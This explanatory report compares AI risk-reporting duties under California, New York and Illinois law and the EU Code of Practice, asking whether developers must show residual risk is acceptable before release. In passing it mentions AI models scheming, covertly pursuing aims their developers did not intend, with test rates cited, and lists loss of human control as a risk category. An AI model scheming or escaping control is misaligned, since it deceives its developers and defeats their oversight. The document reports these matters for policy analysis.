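# Must AI Risk Reports Show That Residual Risk Is Acceptable Before Release, or Only Identify Risks?

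## What a risk report is and what it can be required to find

A risk report is a document in which an AI developer describes the serious harms its model could cause or help someone cause, the tests it ran, and the safeguards it added. Developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, publish these reports when they release a model or file them with a public authority. Some do so because the law requires it, and others follow their own policies. These laws and policies require much of the same content, but they differ on whether a report must conclude that the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after safeguards, is acceptable.

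Suppose a company tests a new model and finds that it can help a novice carry out an attack that would kill a thousand people. The company trains the model to refuse requests for such help and adds a filter to catch any it fails to refuse. Further tests show that these safeguards work most of the time, and the company wants to release the model. An identification standard requires only that the company's report describe the danger, the tests and the safeguards. An acceptability standard also requires the company to find, with reasons, that the remaining danger is acceptable, and the company usually may not release the model without that finding.

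### Risk, residual risk and acceptance

The vocabulary comes from product safety and is much older than frontier AI. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. In the example, the hazard is the model's ability to help with the attack, and the risk is the chance of such an attack in a given year combined with the thousand deaths. Mitigation means any measure that lowers the probability, such as a filter, or the severity, such as a stockpile of antidotes. Residual risk is the risk that remains after mitigation.

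Say that the attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year without safeguards, and that the safeguards stop 90% of attempts. Then:

residual probability = 1/1,000 × (1 − 0.90) = 1/10,000 per year

That figure alone does not determine whether the company should release the model. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a thousand deaths might be worth taking for a model that speeds up medical research, but it would be unreasonable for one that writes slightly better advertisements. It also matters who bears the risk and what further safeguards would cost. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an illustrative limit under which a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million or more of an event with at least 1,000 deaths is unacceptable. The invented model's risk is a thousand times that limit, so it would need safeguards that stop more than 99.99% of attempts. If the limit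 were 1 in 5,000, the model would pass without changes.

Safety engineers therefore treat acceptance as a separate step. In the ISO/IEC guide, risk analysis produces an estimate, and risk evaluation determines whether it exceeds the tolerable level, which is the level people accept in a given context based on society's current values. (The guide treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms.) Every product keeps some residual risk, so the tolerable level cannot be zero. The guide's considerations for setting this level include cost effectiveness and the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, and testing a model cannot show where that balance lies.

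The order of the steps also matters. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) places the writing of acceptance criteria in the planning stage, before the search for hazards begins. The developer then analyzes the risk and compares it with the criteria. If the risk doesn't meet them, the developer adds safeguards and assesses it again.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the safety engineer's term "risk owner" for whoever decides whether to accept a residual risk or spend more on reducing it. For AI models, the risk owner is mostly the developer. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration, not individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

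The 1 in 10,000 figure also assumes that a blocked attacker gives up. If he can try ten times, and each try has an independent 10% chance of getting through, he succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and the residual probability rises to roughly 6.5 in 10,000. The figure also covers only the hazard that the company thought of. IADC Lexicon's *Residual Risk* reproduces, for the drilling industry, the definition from ISO's general risk vocabulary, including a note that residual risk can contain unidentified risk.

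Published test results often don't amount to risk estimates. For example, a model is scheming when it covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research reduced the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and they suggest that the remainder may be part of the residual risk the developer accepts. But those percentages measure how often models misbehaved in tests. Comparing them with a limit on harm would also require knowing how often such behaviour leads to harm in real use, and how bad that harm would be.

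### Five duties, from weakest to strongest

Lawmakers, or a company writing its own policy, can require more or less of a developer. Each duty below adds to the ones above it.

1. Publish the findings. The company describes the hazard, its tests and its safeguards. A reader learns that the model can help with the attack and that the safeguards stop about 90% of attempts, and can form an opinion from there. The reader cannot conclude that anyone, the company included, considers the remaining risk acceptable.

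2. Mitigate the risk. The company must also act on what it found. A reader can now conclude that safeguards exist, though not that they suffice. A filter that stops 10% of attempts is a mitigation too, and it leaves a yearly chance of 9 in 10,000.

3. Explain why going ahead is justified. The reader now has the company's reasons and can attack them. Those reasons may be that the model is valuable to vaccine researchers, or that a rival's model already gives the same help. The company can choose its argument after seeing the results, and it need not argue that the risk is low.

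4. Show that the residual risk meets a criterion. The company compares its 1 in 10,000 with a limit that it or somebody else fixed beforehand. If the evidence is sound, a reader can conclude that the risk lies below a known line, and can notice if the company later moves the line. Whether the line is in the right place remains open, especially where the company drew it. The EU's Code of Practice has this feature: according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers choose their own acceptable level but must define it in advance.

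5. Get an outsider to agree. A regulator or independent reviewer examines the evidence and reaches the same finding. The reader no longer depends on the judgement of the party that profits from the release. How much this is worth turns on the outsider's access and independence, and Ziosi and colleagues list both among the unsolved problems of frontier AI.

Duties to publish and to mitigate are part of an identification standard, while a duty to meet a criterion is part of an acceptability standard. A duty to justify release amounts to an acceptability standard if the company's justification must conclude that the residual risk is acceptable, but not if any reason for release is enough.

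The list is ordered by what a reader may conclude about release, not by how much the reader learns. A company that only has to publish may put out two hundred pages of test results, while one that must meet a criterion may file little more than an assertion that it has met it. Outside review can also apply to requirements lower on the list. For example, an auditor can confirm that a company published everything required without assessing the risk.

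### System cards, risk reports, safety frameworks and safety cases

Developers spread this material over several documents with confusingly similar names. A developer publishes a system card around the time it releases a model, to report the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards to customers, researchers and the public. A developer can write a thorough system card without deciding whether the residual risk is acceptable.

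A company risk report starts from a potential harm and traces it from the hazard, through the safeguards, to the risk that remains. It may cover several models together, including ones the company uses only internally. Its readers often include a regulator or the company's own board. Under California's SB 53, for example, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the public does not see them. In practice, risk reports and system cards overlap. The statute (AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) lets a developer include the risk summaries it must publish at release in a system card.

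The safety framework is the policy behind both. In it, a company commits, before any particular release, to test its frontier models for certain dangers and to add stronger safeguards when a model reaches a given level of ability, called a capability threshold. The company's staff have to follow the framework, and outsiders use it to check whether the company keeps its commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found conditions for halting deployment in nine of twelve published frameworks. A framework can set the test for a model, but deciding whether the model passes requires a separate assessment.

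Of the four documents, only a safety case includes a finding of acceptable risk by definition. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Typically the developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide. Buhl and colleagues stress that a collection of relevant information or a checklist of good practices does not qualify. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer must argue otherwise. The developer must show that it followed its own framework and also explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable.

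A report can state that finding without it being true. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", safety engineers' term for safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision. They also criticize much of the existing work on frontier AI for arguing about safety only at deployment, when other industries start at the design stage.

### From model cards to legal duties

Reporting on AI models began with concern about models that worked worse for some people than for others, such as commercial face recognition that made more errors on darker-skinned women. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a card of one or two pages stating its intended uses, the uses it was unsuited to, and its measured performance for different groups. The card was meant to help readers, from software developers to people affected by a model's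 decisions, judge whether the model suited their purpose. Its author did not have to judge whether the model should be available at all. System cards are now far longer than two pages, but they are still mainly descriptions.

Safety frameworks introduced the idea of a condition on release. METR proposed the concept in 2023, and companies began to publish frameworks in September of that year. In October, ahead of its AI Safety Summit, the British government collected current and proposed practices in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The document already contained most of what an acceptability standard needs: risk thresholds that a company sets in advance, mitigations tied to each threshold, and then a reassessment of the residual risk. It also raised the possibility of acceptance criteria, such as accepting a risk only after reducing it to a level "as low as reasonably practicable".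 The government stated explicitly that it was not mandating any of this. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, by METR's count.

Binding law followed in California. The governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill, in 2024, but signed its successor, SB 53, on September 29, 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives its effective date as January 1, 2026. Large developers must now publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results, by the day they release a model. Their frameworks must describe how they review whether safeguards are adequate when deciding to deploy, but the law does not require them to find the remaining risk acceptable.

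The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission is due to begin enforcing them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers may comply by signing the voluntary Code of Practice. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, signatories determine before release whether a model's systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, are acceptable. If they are not, the signatory adds safeguards and assesses the model again. A large developer that releases the same model in California and the EU in 2026 therefore reports under an identification standard in California and, if it has signed that chapter, under an acceptability standard in the EU.

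## California, New York and Illinois: duties to publish and audit risk assessments

California's legislature passed an acceptability standard for frontier models in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. New York's governor signed one in December 2025, then signed an amendment removing it three months later. Both states now require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. Illinois copied most of California's text in 2026 and added a yearly outside audit. Under all three laws, a developer can report a serious remaining risk and release the model anyway, unless it has promised otherwise in its own safety framework.

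### SB 1047 and the test of unreasonable risk

The California bill, SB 1047, covered models that took 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before releasing one, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", keep the results, and make reasonable efforts to add safeguards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill's successor. The developer would have been barred from releasing the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable such a harm. The bill also provided for outside audits and a state Board of Frontier Models. If a model caused harm, the penalty could reach 10% of what the developer had spent on computing to train it, which is about $10 million for a model at the bill's cost threshold. The Attorney General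 could also seek a court order against the developer.

Earlier drafts set a stiffer duty, requiring a developer to provide "reasonable assurance" that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk. Auditors use that phrase to mean a high but not absolute level of confidence. In August 2024 legislators replaced it with a duty to take "reasonable care" to prevent such risks. Assurance depends on what a developer can show about its model, so no developer can give it if nobody knows how to measure whether a model will help someone build a weapon. A developer in that position can still take reasonable care by taking the precautions that a careful company would take. The ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk stayed in the bill.

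Both phrases belong to the law of negligence. In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand expressed the test as an inequality. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. Take the invented model that carries a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of a thousand deaths. If a court valued each life at $10 million, the loss would be $10 billion and the expected loss $1 million a year. A second filter that halved the remaining risk would save $500,000 a year. The company would be careless to leave it out if it cost $200,000 a year, but not if it cost $3 million.

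With a ban on release, the precaution is withholding the model, and its cost is what the model's users and owner would lose. Most frontier models are worth far more than $1 million a year, so on this arithmetic the risk is reasonable, although it is a thousand times the limit that Buhl and colleagues use as an illustration. If the danger were instead a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a million deaths, the expected loss would be $100 billion a year, and hardly any release could justify it. Courts rarely calculate like this, and a jury might refuse to trade lives for revenue. Still, "unreasonable risk" is a limit, even though it isn't a numerical one. Under SB 1047 the developer would have weighed harm against benefit first, and a court would have reviewed the result only if the Attorney General sued.

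Governor Gavin Newsom's veto message, quoted in the committee's analysis, dealt mostly with which models the bill covered. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, so its strict rules applied to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He wanted rules based on empirical evidence about where AI capabilities were heading, but he also wrote that safety protocols must be adopted and that California could not wait for a catastrophe. A release test with different coverage would have met much of his objection.

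The next bill, SB 53, had no release test. Newsom convened a working group under three academics, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, whose final report in June 2025 emphasized transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. SB 53 adopted the first two. According to the committee's summary, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Late amendments removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also ended public disclosure of assessments of internal use. Anthropic supported the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended it further.

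### New York's release ban, signed and then removed

Unlike SB 1047, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law with its release test intact. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 barred large developers from releasing any frontier model that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison of the act's two versions by the law firm Cooley, gives the definition of critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of model conduct. The act also required a yearly outside compliance audit.

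Hochul had signed the act on the condition, set out in an attached memo, that legislators agree to amend it. On March 27, 2026 she signed the amendments, which removed both the release ban and the audit requirement. Large developers must now publish a frontier AI framework instead of the original "safety and security protocol", and the list of what it must describe comes directly from California's SB 53. The new definition of catastrophic risk, also from California, starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, a lower threshold than in the original act.

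The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its one real condition on release is that a large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file, and have paid its share of the regulator's costs, to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement does not cover the model's risk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, another law firm's summary, lists its contents, which include business names, addresses, major owners and points of contact. A developer that fails to file the statement can owe $1,000 a day.

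The regulator, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, may add reporting or publication requirements. California's law gives no agency this power. The New York office could perhaps use it to require developers to state whether they consider the remaining risk acceptable, and why. A rule against releasing a model with unacceptable risk would be much harder to describe as a publication requirement, especially after the legislature removed exactly such a ban.

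### What SB 53 requires

SB 53's main duties are in section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code. The section applies in full to large frontier developers, which have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. A developer with less revenue whose model meets the same compute threshold has to publish only basic facts about the model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses.

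Subdivision (a) requires the large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics. These include its thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, mitigations, use of outside evaluators, security against theft of the model, and handling of risk from internal use. The fourth topic, how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively inside the company, comes nearest to an acceptability standard. In AGORA's copy of the enacted text, that clause sets no level of adequacy and no clause forbids deployment after an unfavourable review, so a framework could state that the chief executive reads the test results and decides.

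Subdivision (b) requires the developer to review its framework every year. Subdivision (c) requires a report, before or at release, that summarizes the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps taken under the framework. A developer that used no outside evaluators can say so. The report covers only the assessments that the framework requires, so a developer whose framework doesn't require probability estimates need not publish any.

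The definitions also limit what the report contains. A catastrophic risk has to be "foreseeable and material", and the developer makes the first judgement about what is material. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model. A developer can therefore disregard the risk from information that anyone could find in a library or with a search engine, but not from information that is otherwise available only from a rival's chatbot.

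Under subdivision (d), developers must submit the confidential summaries on internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so the public may learn nothing about a model's risks while only the developer's own staff use it.

Subdivision (e) prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, except those made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their framework. Subdivision (f) permits redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. The developer must describe and justify each redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A large developer faces a penalty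 of up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

SB 53 lets a developer decide how much risk to accept but penalizes it for understating that risk. Suppose a company publishes a summary on the morning of a release saying that the model can help a novice carry out an attack that would kill a thousand people, that safeguards stop 90% of attempts, that the estimated remaining probability of such an attack is 1 in 10,000 a year, and that no outsider reviewed these figures. If all of this is true and the company followed its framework, it has complied. It would have broken the law if it had instead claimed that the danger was negligible and its own assessment gave no reasonable basis for the claim.

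The ban on misleading statements also creates a small legal risk for a company that publishes a finding that its remaining risk is acceptable. The Attorney General might call that judgement misleading, and the company would then have to show good faith and reasonable grounds. The company can document a test result such as "Our safeguards stop 90% of attempts", so a cautious lawyer would advise publishing the result and leaving out the judgement.

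SB 53's duties do not replace those under other laws, so people harmed by a model could still try to sue its developer for negligence if it failed to take reasonable care. A published report showing that the developer knew of the danger would be useful evidence for them. The legislature wrote in its findings that safety depends partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but the operative sections impose no such duty. A negligence suit comes after the harm, so it gives little protection against an event that kills thousands or bankrupts the company.

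### Enforcing a developer's own promises

SB 53 comes closest to an acceptability standard in requiring developers to follow their own frameworks, but each developer chooses whether its framework limits risk. If a company's framework bars the release of any model whose yearly probability of a mass-casualty attack exceeds 1 in a million, then releasing the hypothetical model, at 1 in 10,000, breaks the law. If another company's framework requires only that a safety committee review the test results, that company can release the same model once the committee has done so. New York and Illinois also require developers to follow their own frameworks.

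A company therefore takes on more legal risk when it makes a more exact promise. A strict criterion gives it little legal protection, and the Attorney General has an easy case if the company fails to meet it. Vaguer words such as "appropriate" and "where feasible" are safer. Developers can also put their enforceable promises in a separate document from their more ambitious ones, as Anthropic does with its compliance framework. A company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice has promised to judge whether its risks are acceptable, but it need not repeat that promise in its California document.

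The statute gives developers a reason to promise less, and the strength of that reason depends partly on the size of the penalty. A penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of a developer that just qualifies as large, and a much smaller share for the leading companies. The total might be higher if a court counted several violations in one release, which the statute neither provides for nor rules out. For most developers, the publicity of a lawsuit and its use as evidence in other suits would probably do more harm than the penalty. But customers, employees and foreign regulators may reward a strict framework, and such incentives may outweigh the reason to promise less.

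A developer can also change its framework, and after a material modification it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Section 22757.12 doesn't require an outsider to approve the change or limit what counts as a justification. Suppose a company's tests in early June show that its model doesn't meet the company's own criterion. The company loosens the criterion on June 5, releases the model on June 10 and publishes the revised framework on July 1. On a literal reading, it has met every deadline.

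The Attorney General could reply that the law requires compliance with a *published* framework, so the old criterion still applied on June 10. The report due on release day would also have to describe the assessments without misleading anyone about the company's compliance. No provision settles which reading is right. Under either, a company that publishes the weaker criterion the day before release appears to be legally safe. Readers could see that the company weakened its criterion just before a release, which has some value, but they could not hold it to the old one.

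### What an Illinois auditor must find

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois' SB 315 on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as going "a significant step further" than the California and New York laws because of its audits. The Senate voted 52 to 5 for the bill and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Large developers' framework and audit duties begin on January 1, 2028, a year after the act takes effect (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

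Section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an outside party each year to audit its "compliance with the requirements of this Section". The auditor's report must describe whether the developer "has substantially complied" and explain any material deviations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the rules. The other required contents concern the audit itself, such as its methods, personnel and conflicts of interest. The auditor does not have to find that the safeguards are adequate or that the remaining risk is acceptable.

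The scope of the audit therefore depends on what the developer promised. If the framework says that a committee will decide whether safeguards are adequate, the auditor can confirm that the committee met, saw the test results and recorded a decision. If the committee decided that stopping 90% of attempts was enough, the auditor reports compliance, even if the auditor thinks that figure is too low. If the framework instead set a limit of 1 in a million, the auditor would have to compare that limit with the company's estimate of 1 in 10,000 and report a deviation. A strict framework thus leads to a more thorough audit, which gives developers another reason to write a loose framework.

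Two provisions could require auditors to examine the substance of the risk. Section 10 bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor checking compliance with it arguably has to test whether the developer's public claims have a reasonable basis. The auditor could then report a company that called a risk low without evidence. The act also lets developers comply through an equivalent federal scheme if that scheme includes independent audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks", which suggests legislators expected auditors to look at the assessments themselves. But checking that an assessment is honest and follows the stated method does not establish that the risk it describes is acceptable.

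The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it published, but may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

An unfavourable audit does not stop a release. The audit is yearly and not tied to a particular model, so customers may have used a model for months before an auditor reviews how the company approved it. The act penalizes a developer for failing to have an audit or for breaking its framework, but not for receiving a bad report. The Attorney General could use the report as evidence that the developer broke its framework.

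| Text | Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Outside audit | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Yes | Compliance | 10% of training compute cost; 30% for repeats |
| New York RAISE Act as signed in December 2025 | Yes | Compliance, yearly | $10 million; $30 million for repeats |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | No | None | $1 million per violation |
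| New York RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 | No | None | $1 million; $3 million for repeats |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | No | Compliance, yearly | $1 million; $3 million for repeats |

### California's laws on AI auditors

On September 9, 2026, California enacted two laws about the people who carry out such audits. SB 813 began as a much more ambitious bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes a version that would have made developers immune from civil suits over harm from models that a private body had certified. Certification would in effect have settled in advance whether the developer had taken reasonable care. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a later version would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for legal compliance and an advanced one for safety beyond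 what the law requires.

The enacted law contains neither the immunity nor the commission. It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems "necessary for compliance with state law". Since SB 53 does not require a developer to find its risk acceptable, an audit of SB 53 compliance would not need to do so either. An organization with the right expertise could still give an opinion on the risk itself if a developer asked for one.

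SB 813 does not require developers to hire a verification organization or undergo an audit, and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme voluntary. Its main legal effect may be in lawsuits over harm from an AI system, where the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive. A developer could offer the audit as evidence that it took reasonable care, but the injured party could argue that the audit never examined whether the safeguards were good enough.

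AB 1405 regulates the auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must create a public registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct covered audits. An auditor may not negotiate for a job with the company it is auditing, or take on an audit if a financial or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Its report must include a signed statement that it conducted the audit according to the law's rules. This statement is about the audit procedure, so a reader cannot infer from it that the auditor thinks the model is safe.

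### Federal reviews and the threat of preemption

Federal policy has so far relied on voluntary measures. President Trump revoked the previous administration's AI order on his first day in office in January 2025. On June 2, 2026, he signed a new order that sets up a voluntary review of certain frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Developers can decline the review and still release their models.

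The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is also voluntary and is not legally enforceable. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Even if an auditor concluded that a model's remaining risk was unacceptable, the accord would give nobody the legal power to stop the release.

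In March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to preempt state AI laws, meaning to override them with federal law. Cooley noted then that the California and New York acts would remain in force until Congress or the courts acted. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the three nearly identical state laws as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws a national standard in practice already, since the leading developers operate in all three states. If Congress adopted the same model, federal law would require developers to identify risks but not to show that the residual risk is acceptable.

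California's Attorney General has been able to sue under SB 53 since January 1, 2026. New York's enforcement starts on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's framework duty starts in 2028. From January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must also produce a yearly report on safety incidents, but the information will be anonymized and aggregated, so readers will not learn which developer's model was involved.

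## The EU Code of Practice: release only if the risk is judged acceptable

The European Union has a release test much like the one New York enacted and then removed, but for the most capable models it appears only in a voluntary code. The binding law, the AI Act, requires developers of these models only to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, also commit to releasing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

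### What the Act itself requires

Article 55 of the Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The EU threshold is under review, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

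The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the provider's four duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level"; report serious incidents; and keep the model and its hardware secure. None of these duties sets an acceptable level of risk or forbids releasing a model that exceeds it. Even a filter that stopped only 10% of attempted attacks would mitigate the risk, in the ordinary sense of the word.

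The Act does contain an acceptability standard, but it applies to what the Act calls high-risk systems, meaning AI systems with sensitive uses such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Under *Article 9* (the European Commission's official text), both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable" once the provider's safeguards are in place. The provider must also test the system against predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds. The article doesn't specify who judges acceptability. Presumably the provider judges first, since it runs the risk-management process, and an authority may disagree later. Although the article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, the Act's wording is still stricter for these systems than for a model that could help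 somebody build a weapon.

### From a list of risks to an estimate

Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code, and those responsible for its safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow that chapter. The chapter turns "assess and mitigate" into the usual cycle of analysis, comparison with criteria and further safeguards, and the provider must complete this cycle before it puts a model on the market.

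Under Commitment 2 of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, every provider has to consider four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or of powerful decision-makers

Under the Code, a developer must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios for how each could arise. A California developer sets the scope in its own framework, so it has more freedom to leave out a type of risk.

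Commitment 3 covers the risk analysis. The provider gathers evidence from outside the model, such as incident records and expert interviews, then tests the model and works out, step by step, how it could lead to harm. The testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in that scenario would be. They should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter gives 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless it resembles an earlier, accepted model or the provider searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the provider must treat the missing outside test as an extra source of uncertainty.

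The provider then estimates the probability and severity of each harm. The estimate can be numerical, such as a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a thousand deaths, but the chapter also allows a score such as "moderate" or a pairing such as "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". Two companies could therefore describe the same danger in terms that can't be compared.

### Tiers, safety margins and the decision to proceed

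Commitment 4 contains the acceptability standard. In its safety framework, the provider defines risk tiers for each of the four specified risks. The provider bases each tier on what the model can do and may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or a risk estimate. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. For other risks, the provider may use a different kind of criterion if tiers aren't suitable.

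Suppose the company measures how many steps of a harmless practice task novices can complete with the model's help. It starts tier one at 20%, tier two at 50% and tier three at 80%. The new model scores 46%, which puts it in tier one. But the testers may not have found everything the model can do, so the company adds 10 points. The adjusted score of 56% puts the model in tier two, and the company must apply the safeguards its framework lists for that tier.

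The model hasn't reached tier three, but the company can release one that does if it has adequate safeguards for that tier. The tier gives advance notice, because the company has to describe in its framework the safeguards it would need there and estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far.

A capability tier also doesn't set a limit on harm. CSET describes providers comparing their risk estimates with predefined tiers, but Measure 4.1 lets a provider define the tiers by capability alone, as long as it takes the estimates into account in its final determination. The measure requires the provider to justify how its use of the tiers ensures that the risk is acceptable. For example, a company that has installed the filter it requires for tier-two models must still explain why a tier-two model with that filter is safe enough.

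The safety margin allows for the assessment being wrong. It must account for the possibility that the model may improve after the assessment, that the tests may have missed something, and that people may get around the safeguards. The chapter requires an "appropriate" margin but gives no size. If the company had set a numerical limit of 1 in 5,000 a year, its estimate of 1 in 10,000 would be half the limit and would pass with any margin smaller than a factor of two. An attacker who can try ten times raises the true figure to about 6.5 in 10,000, more than three times the limit. A company that left repeated attempts out of its estimate would need a much wider margin to make up for the omission.

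The provider must judge the overall risk as well as each separate one, and the two can come apart. Say that the model poses all four specified risks, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a similarly severe event. Each passes a limit of 1 in 5,000. The chance of at least one such event is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁴ ≈ 4/10,000

which is twice that limit. The chapter doesn't explain how to combine the risks, and if the estimates are four scores of "moderate", there is nothing to add up. Commitment 4 also mentions neither benefits nor costs. It leaves open whether a provider may accept more risk from a more useful model, a trade that the "unreasonable risk" test in the vetoed California bill would have allowed.

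Measure 4.2 commits signatories to "only proceed" with developing or using a model if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. The same applies if they can foresee that the risks will soon stop being acceptable. Because the commitment covers development, a company whose partly trained model fails this test should fix the problem before training it further.

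### The Model Report

The provider explains its decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, in a Safety and Security Model Report. Much of the report resembles a long system card. It contains all the test results that bear on the systemic risks, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards, and any available reports by outside evaluators.

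Measure 7.2 requires information that a system card can leave out. The provider must give "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable", including its safety margins. It must describe how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced that decision. It must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For the invented model, the justification might no longer hold if somebody published a method that defeats the filter in more than 10% of attempts, or if the company connected the model to laboratory software.

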